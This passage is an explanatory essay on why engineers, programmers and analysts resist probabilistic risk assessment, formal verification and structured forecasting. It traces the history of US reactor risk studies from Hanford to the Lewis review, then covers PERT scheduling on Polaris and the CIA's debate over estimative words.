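# Why practitioners resist new verification and risk assessment methods

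## What the three methods ask practitioners to change

Since the 1950s, engineers, statisticians and government officials have proposed many methods to make safety decisions and predictions more accurate. Three of them have long been disputed. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) identifies how a system can fail and estimates how likely each failure is and what it would cause. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking the steps, to show that a program or chip design meets a written specification. Structured forecasting has people state predictions as numbers and scores them against what happens.

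Each method has had champions, and each has met opposition from practitioners, the specialists whose daily work it would change. These have included reactor engineers, programmers, intelligence analysts and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. All three methods require practitioners to write down judgements they used to make from experience, in a form that an outsider can check.

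### Probabilistic risk assessment

Early reactor designers worked from a fixed list of accidents. *WASH-1400* (Bartel 2016), a short history of reactor risk assessment, explains that the Atomic Energy Commission, the first US regulator of nuclear power, required them to plan for every "credible" event that could lead to a major release of radiation. Loss of outside electricity counted as credible. Designers could leave out a meteor strike, which was possible but not considered credible. If an event on the list led to unacceptable damage, they added a backup component or widened a safety margin. Engineers call this the deterministic approach. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis 2003) considers the name a mistake because the approach also dealt with probabilities, since engineers acted to make failures less likely without knowing by how much.

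PRA puts numbers on those judgements. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, wrote what became its standard definition. In their account a risk analysis answers three questions:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

The analyst writes one row for each scenario, with its probability and damage, and the whole table is the risk. Kaplan and Garrick warned against reducing the table to a single number by multiplying probability by damage. One chance in a million of killing 10,000 people and one chance in 100 of killing one person give the same product, but few people would treat them as the same risk.

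Engineers often answer the second question by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a system failure down into the component failures that could cause it. Bell Laboratories developed the technique in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. Logic gates join the branches. An AND gate means that everything below it must fail to cause the failure above it, and an OR gate means that one failure is enough.

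Suppose a plant has two backup cooling pumps, either of which can provide enough cooling alone. Each fails to start once in 1,000 demands. Cooling is lost only if both pumps fail, so the tree has a single AND gate. If the failures are independent, the engineer multiplies the two probabilities to get a one-in-a-million chance of losing cooling.

Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood or the same mistake by the same maintenance crew. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The tree needs another branch:

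- Both pumps fail (OR gate)
  - A shared cause disables both pumps: 0.0001
  - Both pumps fail separately (AND gate): 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081

The total is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the first answer. Adding the second pump now cuts the probability of failure by a factor of ten, instead of the factor of a thousand in the first calculation. In its handbook for analysing events at plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor regulation in the 1970s, describes this split as the beta factor model, a simple choice when data are scarce.

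A tenth is high for pumps. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2021) estimates from failure reports at US reactors that the shared portion for a typical pair of components is about 2%, down from 4% in older data. The estimate is 3.7% for motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps that fail to start, and it reaches 15% for the debris screens on a plant's water intake in extreme environmental conditions. Even 2% would make the double failure in the example about 20 times as likely as it would be if the failures were independent.

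The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011 shows how a shared cause works. An earthquake cut off outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started as designed. The tsunami arrived about 41 minutes later. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the tsunami damaged generators, pumps, batteries and electrical panels together, and five of the six units lost alternating-current power within five minutes. One air-cooled generator at Unit 6, which stood above the flood level, kept running.

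Under PRA, designers can no longer declare an accident incredible and leave it off the list, or assume that a backup adds as much safety as it appears to. Analysts also rank the scenarios, which changes what gets attention first. Apostolakis gives the example of a US Army chemical weapons incinerator at Tooele, Utah, where analysts found that the main danger to workers was vapour building up and igniting in an airlock that fed a furnace. The plant was still under construction, so the builders added a vent and the operators limited how long any item could stay in the airlock.

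### Formal verification

Apostolakis lists software among the things PRA does not handle well, and credits risk analysts with refusing to take software failure rates from models with dubious assumptions. Pumps wear out and leave a record of breakdowns, but a program does not wear out, as Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center pointed out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A program's faults are there from the first day, and it either meets its specification or does not.

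Programmers have traditionally looked for those faults by testing: they run the program on chosen inputs and inspect the results. Formal verification asks them to state beforehand what the program must do, and then to prove that it does so for every permitted input. The statement usually has two parts. A precondition says what must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition says what must be true afterwards. Here is a one-line program that calculates a drug dose:

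- Precondition: weight is between 0 and 100 kilograms
- Program: dose := 5 × weight
- Postcondition: dose is at most 500 milligrams

The program sets the dose to five times the weight. To prove it correct, the practitioner replaces "dose" in the postcondition with the expression that the program assigns to it. The postcondition becomes "5 × weight is at most 500", which is true because the precondition limits the weight to at most 100. Testing the program at 40, 70 and 100 kilograms checks only those three weights, while the proof covers every weight the precondition allows.

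The proof covers only patients who meet the precondition. A patient who weighs 120 kilograms does not meet it and would receive 600 milligrams, though the proof would still be valid. The specification itself may also be wrong. If the pharmacist's limit was 400 milligrams and somebody copied it as 500, the proof would still be valid, and a patient who weighs 90 kilograms would receive 450 milligrams from a verified program.

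Verification tools differ mainly in how much of the work they automate. With a proof assistant, a person writes the proof and the computer checks each step. A model checker searches every state that a model of the system can reach and, if it finds a violation of the specification, reports the steps that led to it. Static analysis checks code without running it, looking for particular kinds of error, such as access to memory that the program should not touch.

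Wrong specifications turn up in professional work. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that the proofs had not caught in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries whose developers advertise formal verification. Nine were in code outside the proofs, and four were in the verified specifications and in a proof. According to Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, one of them arose because a copying error put the wrong constant in a specification, and the proof confirmed that the code matched it. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software (2026), placed two of the bugs in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard meant to withstand quantum computers.

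A libcrux developer defends the method in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, writing that over a decade of projects, bugs repeatedly appeared in the unverified parts while large verified components stayed free of them. Kobeissi's count supports the first claim, since most of the faults were outside the proofs, but the four inside them count against the second. Both sides accept that a proof does not replace testing and review, which the developer calls as essential for verified libraries as for any other.

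Verification requires programmers to change how they write programs, not just to add a check at the end. Programmers often work out what a program should do while writing it. With verification, they have to work this out first and write it down as a mathematical specification. If they later change their minds, they have to revise the specification and often the proof as well. They also no longer get to decide when a program has been tested enough.

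### Structured forecasting

Structured forecasting requires analysts to pose a question with a clear answer and a closing date, and to give a probability instead of the usual "likely" or "possible". Many decisions depend on single events for which nobody has a failure record or a proof, such as whether a government will fall by June or a project will finish on time. If an analyst writes that the government is "likely" to fall and it survives, the analyst can say that the word allowed for it, and the reader cannot dispute this.

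A probability for an event that can happen only once can sound meaningless. Kaplan and Garrick addressed this by imagining a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. They defined a probability of 0.632 as the confidence a person would have, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be 632 or lower. A forecaster who gives the fall of a government an 80% chance is therefore as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 800 or lower.

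One common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it does not. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Some published results add the squared errors for the event happening and for it not happening, which doubles every score.

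Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, forecasting 80% gives an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while forecasting 100% gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. In general, if the forecaster believes the probability is q and forecasts p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q.

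One score shows very little, because a good 80% forecast will miss one time in five. Over a few hundred questions, the averages begin to show who forecasts better, and the method then affects people's rank and reputation. A junior analyst may do better than the head of the department on the same questions, averaging 0.15 against 0.25, and anyone with the spreadsheet can see it. Forecasting removes some of the authority that comes with seniority, as well as the protection of vague words.

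### Why nobody can check very small probabilities by experience

Scoring works for events that happen fairly often. But the probabilities that matter most in safety are tiny, and a long run without accidents is weaker evidence about them than people tend to assume.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons that an operation can be risky even if it has not yet caused a complication. The rule of thumb is that if n patients have had the operation without the complication, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is above 30. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 3/n, that chance is about 5%, and it is smaller for any higher p.

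A hundred operations without a complication cannot rule out a complication rate of 3%. To support a claim of one failure in 10 million, an engineer needs about 30 million trials without a failure.

For the two pumps, supporting the figure of one in a million by experience would take 3 million occasions without a joint failure, which would take a hundred plants 2,500 years of monthly tests. The same plants could establish the failure rate of a single pump in a year or two, because that takes only a few thousand trials. PRA gets its small numbers by combining larger ones that operators can check, and the weakness lies in the combination. Joint failures are rare, so there is less data on the share that comes from common causes than on the failure rate of one pump. Data on pumps also cannot reveal a scenario that the analyst did not include.

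The Brier score also fails at this scale because it barely distinguishes very small probabilities, even when one is a thousand times another. If one forecaster gives an accident a chance of one in 1,000 and another gives it one in a million, both scores will be zero to five decimal places if no accident happens, and close to 1 if one does.

The numbers are even worse for software. Regulators have required critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours or flights. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

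Champions of formal verification took this as an argument for their method. On a web page that Butler curated, the NASA team at Langley concluded that developers of life-critical systems have no choice but to use formal methods, the family of mathematical techniques that includes verification, because nobody can measure such reliability. The premise is sound, but it does not justify the conclusion. A proof removes one class of error but leaves any errors in the specification and the unverified code, so it does not guarantee a failure rate of one in a billion either. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complained that nobody was collecting the obvious evidence of how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. They also noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible since 1990. The doubt then shifts to whether the test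 equipment can be trusted.

### What counts as resistance

Resistance can take four forms: refusal, delay, use for show, and use without effect on decisions. At the plant with two pumps, managers might decline to draw a fault tree, or keep putting it off until the next budget. They might commission one after the design is final, because a regulator expects one on file. Or they might draw it carefully, learn that a flood would disable both pumps, and leave both in the basement. The last form is the hardest to see from outside, since the organisation has the method and the staff to run it. Apostolakis accused NASA of this in 2003. Critics were calling the agency's old risk figures for the Space Shuttle inaccurate, but Apostolakis thought it more important that NASA had done very little with them.

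A decision may stay unchanged because the analysis confirmed that the existing design was good, which is not resistance. Nor is resistance necessarily a fault. Research on how innovations spread offers several explanations for it, and in some cases the simplest is that the practitioners were right. Littlewood and Strigini, who favour probabilities, describe colleagues they respect who are "dead set against" using them for design faults. These colleagues think that such figures are impossible to obtain, and that demanding them wastes money and tempts people into self-delusion. The 3/n arithmetic largely supports them. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a dispute over which safety practice is better is already a dispute about how often accidents will follow, so it involves probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down.

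Kaplan and Garrick met a similar objection from critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the 1975 federal assessment of accident risks at US reactors. The critics said that any list of scenarios is finite, and that the danger lies in the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding a row to the table for "other" scenarios, with its own probability. They noted that such events had not happened yet, which is some evidence about their frequency, though by the 3/n rule it is weak evidence when there is little operating experience. Their second, stronger reply was that whatever a country does instead of building reactors also has consequences nobody has thought of, so the objection is not a reason to prefer either choice.

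That reply suggests judging an objection by whether the existing practice has the same defect. An engineer who rejects the one-in-a-million figure for the two pumps because it ignores floods is right, and the remedy is to add a branch for floods to the fault tree. An engineer who rejects fault trees altogether and trusts that two pumps are enough has also overlooked floods, and leaves no diagram in which a colleague could notice the omission.

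## Calculating the odds of a reactor accident, 1950 to 1979

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wanted accident probabilities for its reactors long before anyone knew how to calculate them. For two decades, attempts either failed or produced figures so far apart that the AEC's own engineers distrusted them all. The agency still ordered a full calculation in 1972, as much for political reasons as for safety.

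### The attempt at Hanford

The search began at Hanford in Washington state, where the AEC's reactors made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The agency's panel of outside experts, the Reactor Safeguards Committee, considered them the least safe reactors it had. The committee, led by the physicist Edward Teller, used a formula for how much empty land a reactor needed around it:

distance in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

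A reactor of 250,000 kilowatts needed an exclusion radius of five miles. Bartel's map shows that circles of the required size around the Hanford reactors crossed the site boundary. The country needed the plutonium, so the committee looked for another kind of reassurance. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that in 1950 the committee's members noted that other industries routinely estimated risk as a probability. They wrote that they would stop worrying if somebody could show that the chance of a disaster was one in a million.

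In 1953 General Electric's director of statistics at Hanford, which the company ran for the government, proposed a way to calculate the odds of a reactor disaster. The memorandum, "The Evaluation of Probability of Disaster", described a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. Analysts could study each link separately and then combine the results, as they still do in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA).

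Eight months later the company gave up. Its staff could not think of all the paths to failure, and their records of past failures were in the wrong form for the statistical method. None of the statisticians or engineers knew both reactors and statistics. General Electric went on studying how often components and systems failed, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they still had no working model of a whole plant. Better records and mixed teams could solve some of these problems, but no amount of data would guarantee that the analysts had thought of every path to failure.

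### WASH-740 and its update

In 1957 Congress was preparing the Price-Anderson Act, which arranged insurance for nuclear accidents, and its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted to know how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory responded with a report known as WASH-740. The analysts assumed that a large reactor suddenly lost its cooling water, and that the emergency cooling system and the containment building around the reactor both failed. They estimated 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage.

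The AEC also wanted to state how unlikely such an accident was, but it had no method for estimating this, so it polled experts. Bartel writes that some refused to give a number because they thought the probability was unknowable and that any figure would encourage people to believe it could be calculated. The AEC used the poll to estimate the chance at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. It conceded that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value.

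The experts who refused to estimate the odds had good reason. By the 3/n rule, supporting a figure of one in a million would take three million reactor-years without an accident, and in 1957 commercial nuclear power had hardly begun. But a death toll without credible odds helped opponents of nuclear power, who often quoted it. Dixy Lee Ray, who later chaired the AEC, called the report an "albatross around our necks".

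In 1964 the Joint Committee asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to improve the result. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that the same methods applied to larger reactors might give a higher death toll, and the worst case did rise, to perhaps 45,000 deaths. The AEC then tried again to put the toll in context with probabilities, and obtained two estimates.

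Planning Research Corporation concluded from the small amount of operating data that the chance of a major accident was at most one in 500 per reactor-year. At that limit, 1,000 reactors would have an average of two major accidents a year. The second estimate combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, and Wellock gives its result as between one in 10^8 and one in 10^16 per reactor-year. Even the higher of these figures means an average of one accident in 100 million years of reactor operation.

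These figures did not strictly contradict each other, because the first was an upper limit and the second was an attempt to calculate the true value. The upper limit could not have been much lower with so little experience to base it on. The AEC came to believe that the second calculation had mishandled common-cause failures. The regulatory staff judged the estimates useless, and the AEC did not publish the update.

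### The Farmer curve and the failed-shutdown dispute

Some engineers outside the AEC kept working on the idea. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, thought it was arbitrary to regulate by a fixed list of accidents. In 1967 he proposed considering a whole range of accidents, each with its probability and consequences. He plotted the radioactive iodine that each accident would release against its probability, and drew a line that no accident should cross. The line required a release ten times larger to be more than ten times rarer, because Farmer believed that people minded one large accident more than many small ones.

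Two years later, Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean in California, compared the risks and benefits of many technologies to ask "How safe is safe enough?" He calculated that nuclear power was safer than almost all of them.

Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, doubted that analysts had considered every way a reactor could fail, that their models matched the failures that would really happen, and that they had enough data on failure rates. These were doubts about the accuracy of the calculated odds. He did not claim that fault trees were useless, and engineers were already using them to compare designs.

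Meanwhile the AEC was losing its best argument for doing without probabilities. Until 1966 it could say that even the worst accident would harm nobody, because the containment building would hold. That year its advisers recognised that the core of a large reactor might melt through the reactor vessel and then breach the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later explained that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that one was very improbable, which was a claim about probability even if nobody calculated it.

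General Electric proposed to rely on emergency cooling systems with so many backups that a core would not melt, so that the AEC could relax its containment requirements. It also wanted the AEC to evaluate accidents by probability. Clifford Beck, an AEC adviser, answered that the company did not appreciate the value of "independent lines of defense which differ in nature". Beck's objection was sound, since extra pumps of the same kind can all fail from the same cause. But General Electric correctly argued that the AEC's list of accidents overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious ones, as the Reactor Safety Study later confirmed.

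The company damaged its own case most in a dispute over emergency shutdowns. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety committee, pointed out that a typical plant has an upset every year that requires a rapid shutdown, such as a loss of the water supply to its boilers. Epler estimated that shutdown systems failed about once in every 1,000 times they were needed, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect one failed shutdown a year. The estimate allowed for single causes that could disable several components at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

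All four US reactor manufacturers replied that a failed shutdown was not credible. General Electric put the chance at 2.4 × 10^-15, or about one in 400 trillion. Hanauer called this "nonsense" and told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities". Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

Numbers as small as General Electric's usually come from treating failures as independent. The company also had a commercial interest in the answer, which gave regulators another reason to distrust the method. The dispute led the AEC staff to write down a numerical safety goal for the first time. The goal was a one in a million chance of a major accident, and a one in 10 million chance of any single scenario. Wellock notes that nobody could verify such a goal without generations of operating experience.

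### Why the AEC ordered the study

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, a critic of the AEC's weapons tests, asked to see the unpublished update of WASH-740. The AEC refused but promised a new study. It planned to spend about $200,000 and assigned a few people, but they made no progress because they were busy with licence applications.

A new law required federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their decisions, and in 1971 a court ruled that the AEC had not done enough to comply. The AEC left the worst accidents out of its assessments because it judged their probability to be one in 100 million, too low to be credible. The new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for that judgement. Its demand exposed a weakness in the position of engineers who rejected probabilities, because the AEC was already using one to decide which accidents to ignore and had no calculation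 to support it.

In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to plan the study. Hanauer had become willing to try it, but he was worried. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" he wrote. Rasmussen warned him that the results would lack precision.

People at the AEC wanted different things from the study. R. E. Hollingsworth, the general manager, thought it would "bury WASH-740". James Schlesinger, the chairman, expected it to show that existing designs were far safer than they needed to be. Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, remembered the failed update and did not want the team to study consequences until it had convincing probabilities. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. Ramey did think the study could be useful for public relations,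 and had the team add a section comparing nuclear risks with those of cars and aeroplanes.

Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran the project day to day, wanted a tool for regulators. He thought risk assessment could settle problems such as failed shutdowns and make the regulatory staff more capable.

Many specialists still thought it impossible to quantify the risk of a reactor accident. In 1973 a task force of the AEC's own regulatory staff concluded that reactors were too complex for a quantified risk assessment, according to Garrick, the co-author of the three-question definition of risk. By then critics were threatening to sue for the WASH-740 update, and the AEC decided it would have to release the document. In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. He had done little fault-tree work by then, and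 the figure was mostly judgement. It was the number the commissioners had hoped to hear, and Ramey finally agreed to the full study.

### What the Reactor Safety Study found

The study, also known as WASH-1400, took three years and employed nearly 60 experts. Its leaders recruited specialists from outside the AEC, especially from aerospace, where engineers already used fault trees. Garrick credits this decision for much of the study's success. The team had both people who understood reactors and people who understood probability, a combination the Hanford group had lacked.

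Its main innovation was to join fault trees to event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could happen next, branching at each safety system according to whether it works or fails. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one of those systems to its possible causes, and gives the probability of that failure. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the fault tree shows that emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The chance of both happening is then one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The analysts added up the probabilities of the sequences that ended in a melted core, then estimated how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would harm.

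The Reactor Safety Study examined two plants in detail, one for each of the main US reactor types. Where nuclear records were scarce, it used failure rates from other industries or estimates from experienced engineers.

The draft, published in August 1974, put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, about 60 times higher than the one in a million that nuclear experts had repeated since 1950. For 100 reactors, that rate meant one core melt every 170 years instead of every 10,000. The team also concluded that a core melt would usually do much less harm than people feared.

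The study's ranking of causes was just as surprising. Regulators had built their rules around a sudden break of the largest cooling pipe, but the study found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures mattered more. Engineers could use the ranking to decide where to look for problems even if the overall estimate was wrong. In 1975 Levine used the results to check the existing regulations and found some too strict and others too weak.

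The public mostly saw the executive summary of the final report, which appeared in October 1975, after the NRC had replaced the AEC as regulator. On its first page, the NRC acknowledged that the risks had been "estimated, rather than measured". The charts that followed compared the estimates with death rates from other accidents and from natural disasters. Ray had already told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind at poker twice. Comparisons like these presented very uncertain estimates as if they were as reliable as well-measured risks.

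### The Lewis review

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall held hearings on the study and asked the NRC to have an independent group write a new summary. The NRC commissioned a technical review instead. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, chaired a panel of seven that included past critics and defenders of the study. One member was Herbert Kouts of Brookhaven, who, as Garrick recalls, had doubted that anyone could estimate the probability of a reactor accident.

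In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the combination of fault trees and event trees sound and the best tool available. They recommended that the NRC use it more widely and move faster, and criticised the agency for not refocusing its research and inspections on the accidents that the study had shown mattered most. They pointed out that plants had already dealt with a faulty valve arrangement that the study had identified as the main contributor to core melts in one type of reactor. Only one panel member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that analysts could ever use the method to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had yet proved.

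The panel could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability of one in 17,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty. The team claimed to be accurate to within a factor of five, which would put the probability between one in 3,400 and one in 85,000. The panel could not say how much wider the range should be.

Their harshest criticism concerned common-cause failures. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to shut a reactor down, the study team calculated a low figure and a high one:

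- Low: the rods fail independently, each once in 10,000 times, so all three fail together once in 10^12 times.
- High: whenever one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that all of them do, so all three fail together once in 10^6 times.

The team then multiplied the two figures and took the square root, which gave one in 10^9. The panel said that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have given roughly one in a million, several hundred times higher. The low figure did not belong in the calculation, because it was based on the assumption that the rods had no common cause of failure, which was the point in question.

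NRC staff had since found a better way to estimate how often shutdown systems fail, using the relay defect in West Germany. That defect was the one case of a shutdown system found inoperable in 659 reactor-years of US and foreign experience. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for about two weeks on average, so a shutdown system would be out of action about 0.006% of the time. It would therefore fail roughly once in 17,000 demands, four or five times as often as the study had estimated for the whole shutdown system. That rate is about 25 billion times General Electric's figure, so Hanauer had been right to call the figure nonsense. Epler's one in 1,000 was too high, but by a factor of less than 20.

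The study made another weak calculation about the Browns Ferry fire. In March 1975 a fire at that Alabama plant damaged several supposedly independent safety systems at once. The last four working pressure-relief valves failed after five and a half hours because their shared air supply ran out. The study team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

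They found errors in both directions:

- Fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error seemed more important than the study suggested. An earthquake shakes the whole plant at once, but the team had used its square-root method there too.
- Workers can also rescue a plant, as they did at Browns Ferry, and the study gave little credit for this.
- The team applied results from two reactors to about 100 without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Many of the others lacked an automatic feature that, at one of the two, made a core melt after a failed shutdown ten times less likely.
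- The number of later cancer deaths might be about five times higher than estimated, though certainly not more than ten times.

The panel also found the report almost impossible to check. It was nearly a foot thick and had no index. The panel compared looking for a final answer in it to looking for the verb in a German sentence. The staff had often been defensive towards outside reviewers. One reviewer counted 45 deficiencies in the draft and found 34 of them still in the final version. The panel objected most to the executive summary, which had a "soothing tone" and did not make the uncertainty clear. Its charts compared only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers, and the staff had ignored requests to say so on the charts.

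The panel did not accept every criticism. Some critics had dismissed the study because it relied on personal judgements of probability. The panel replied that experienced people can judge odds well, as betting on horse races shows, and that such judgements are acceptable if the report makes clear which numbers are opinions. Others had complained that the team fitted the same type of statistical curve to all its data. The panel agreed that some fits were poor, but thought the error was at most a factor of two or three. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had accused the team of dishonesty over a memo that raised the option of collecting only favourable evidence about quality control. The panel rejected the charge because the memo's author had recommended against that option, but it strongly disapproved of anyone having considered it. Von Hippel dissociated himself from that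 part of the panel's report.

The panel agreed with critics that no list of accidents can be complete, but thought this mattered only if the missing ones would add much to the total. In the three years since the study, nobody had shown that an omitted accident would double the total, though some members suspected that someone would.

These findings largely support Hanauer's earlier doubts. The team had underrated some ways for a reactor to fail, some of its models did not match real failures, and much of its data was sparse. All three problems made the total unreliable but affected the ranking of causes much less. The task force that had called a quantified assessment impossible in 1973 was wrong, unless it meant one with a trustworthy total. The engineers who preferred the old list of accidents were no better protected against omissions, because their list had given too little attention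 to small leaks.

### The NRC withdraws its support

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. It said that the summary did not adequately convey the consequences of accidents or the uncertainty of their probabilities, that the peer review had been inadequate, and that nobody should use the absolute risk figures uncritically. It also recognised that the study offered important insights. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study".

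The judgement was narrower than the headline implied, but people inside the agency also took it as a warning. Thomas Murley, an NRC staff member, recalled that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*. The Lewis panel had asked for more risk assessment, but regulators immediately became more wary of it. Levine, now the NRC's head of research, began new studies to fill the gaps in the old one. Most of them started only after the accident at Three Mile Island two months later, in which operators failed to recognise a small leak through a valve that had stuck open.

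## Probabilities in missile schedules and intelligence reports, 1957 to 1980

While the Atomic Energy Commission was trying to estimate the odds of a reactor accident, two other parts of the US government were trying to attach numbers to expert judgement. The Navy wanted to know how likely its missile contractors were to finish on time, and its engineers accepted the new method largely for show. At the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), a senior official wanted analysts to agree on what "probable" meant, but some colleagues openly refused to change how they wrote.

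### Scheduling the Polaris missile

In 1957 the Navy's Special Projects Office, under Rear Admiral William Raborn, set out to build Polaris, the first US submarine-launched ballistic missile. *How PERT Transformed Project Management*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, puts the number of components at about 250,000. The office asked Booz Allen and the manufacturer Lockheed for help, and the result was the Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT).

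A PERT plan is a diagram of tasks, with lines showing which ones must finish before others can start. For each task, an engineer gives an optimistic time (a), a most likely time (m) and a pessimistic time (b). The planner then calculates:

- Expected time = (a + 4m + b) / 6
- Standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

The standard deviation measures how far the actual time is likely to be from the expected time. If an engineer thinks a valve will probably take 6 weeks but could take as few as 4 or as many as 14, the expected time is (4 + 24 + 14) / 6, or 7 weeks, and the standard deviation is 10 / 6, or about 1.7 weeks. The expected time is a week longer than the most likely time because the valve could take up to 8 weeks longer than the most likely time but at most 2 weeks less.

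The planner next finds the longest chain of tasks, called the critical path, and adds up its expected times. To find the uncertainty of the total, the planner adds the squares of the standard deviations and takes the square root. Nine tasks like the valve, one after another, have an expected time of 63 weeks and a standard deviation of 5 weeks. If the total follows a bell curve, the chance of finishing within 68 weeks is about 84%.

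That figure is often too optimistic. The calculation treats delays as independent, the same mistake engineers make when they ignore common-cause failures. If one unreliable supplier delays all nine tasks together, the standard deviation could be as high as 15 weeks, and the chance of taking more than 78 weeks rises from about 0.1% to about 16%. The calculation also covers only one chain of tasks. If ten independent chains like this one must all finish before launch, the chance that they all finish within 68 weeks is about 18%.

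These flaws did little harm on Polaris because few people relied on the calculations. Sapolsky (1972), in *The Polaris System Development*, found that PERT served as much to protect the programme from outside interference as to manage it. An abstract of his PERT findings goes further, stating that PERT had nothing directly to do with the missile's technical success. The office's technical managers soon saw that it was of little use. Formal resistance faded when people realised that Raborn wanted "the facade, not the substance".

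The facade was useful because Polaris depended on people who could not judge the engineering. Members of Congress were tired of weapons projects that grew to $400 million or $500 million before anyone noticed a mistake. Representative Chet Holifield complained of this in a hearing reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *The myth of PERT* (2019), and promised to look at PERT "very closely". Sapolsky, quoted in Laufer (2014), wrote that all that mattered was that "certain people for a certain period of time believed" in the system. The office won its battles for money and priority, and kept the auditors away.

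Some contractors also kept the official plan separate from the real one. In PMI's *Some Reflections on PERT and Project Management*, a former planner at the Martin company recalls trying to finish work a month or two before the contract required. The planners did not want the government to know this, so they gave it a PERT network that followed the contract dates. Another participant reports, as hearsay, that PERT helped the Navy control its Polaris subcontractors, which fits Sapolsky's milder verdict in the 1972 book that PERT was partly a management tool.

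Engwall (2012), in *PERT, Polaris, and the realities of project execution*, reviewed Sapolsky's book, upheld its findings and asked why project management researchers had ignored them. Engwall argues that planning techniques help groups coordinate, win trust from outsiders and make the future seem predictable. A network diagram can help people coordinate even if its probabilities are poor, because it shows who is waiting for whom. Polaris is therefore weak evidence against probabilistic scheduling, since its managers hardly tried it, and even weaker evidence in favour, though many organisations adopted PERT because of the missile's success.

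### Kent's scale and the "poets"

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a report that represents the joint view of the US intelligence agencies, called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior member of the CIA office that wrote it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered 65%, which shocked the official, who had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

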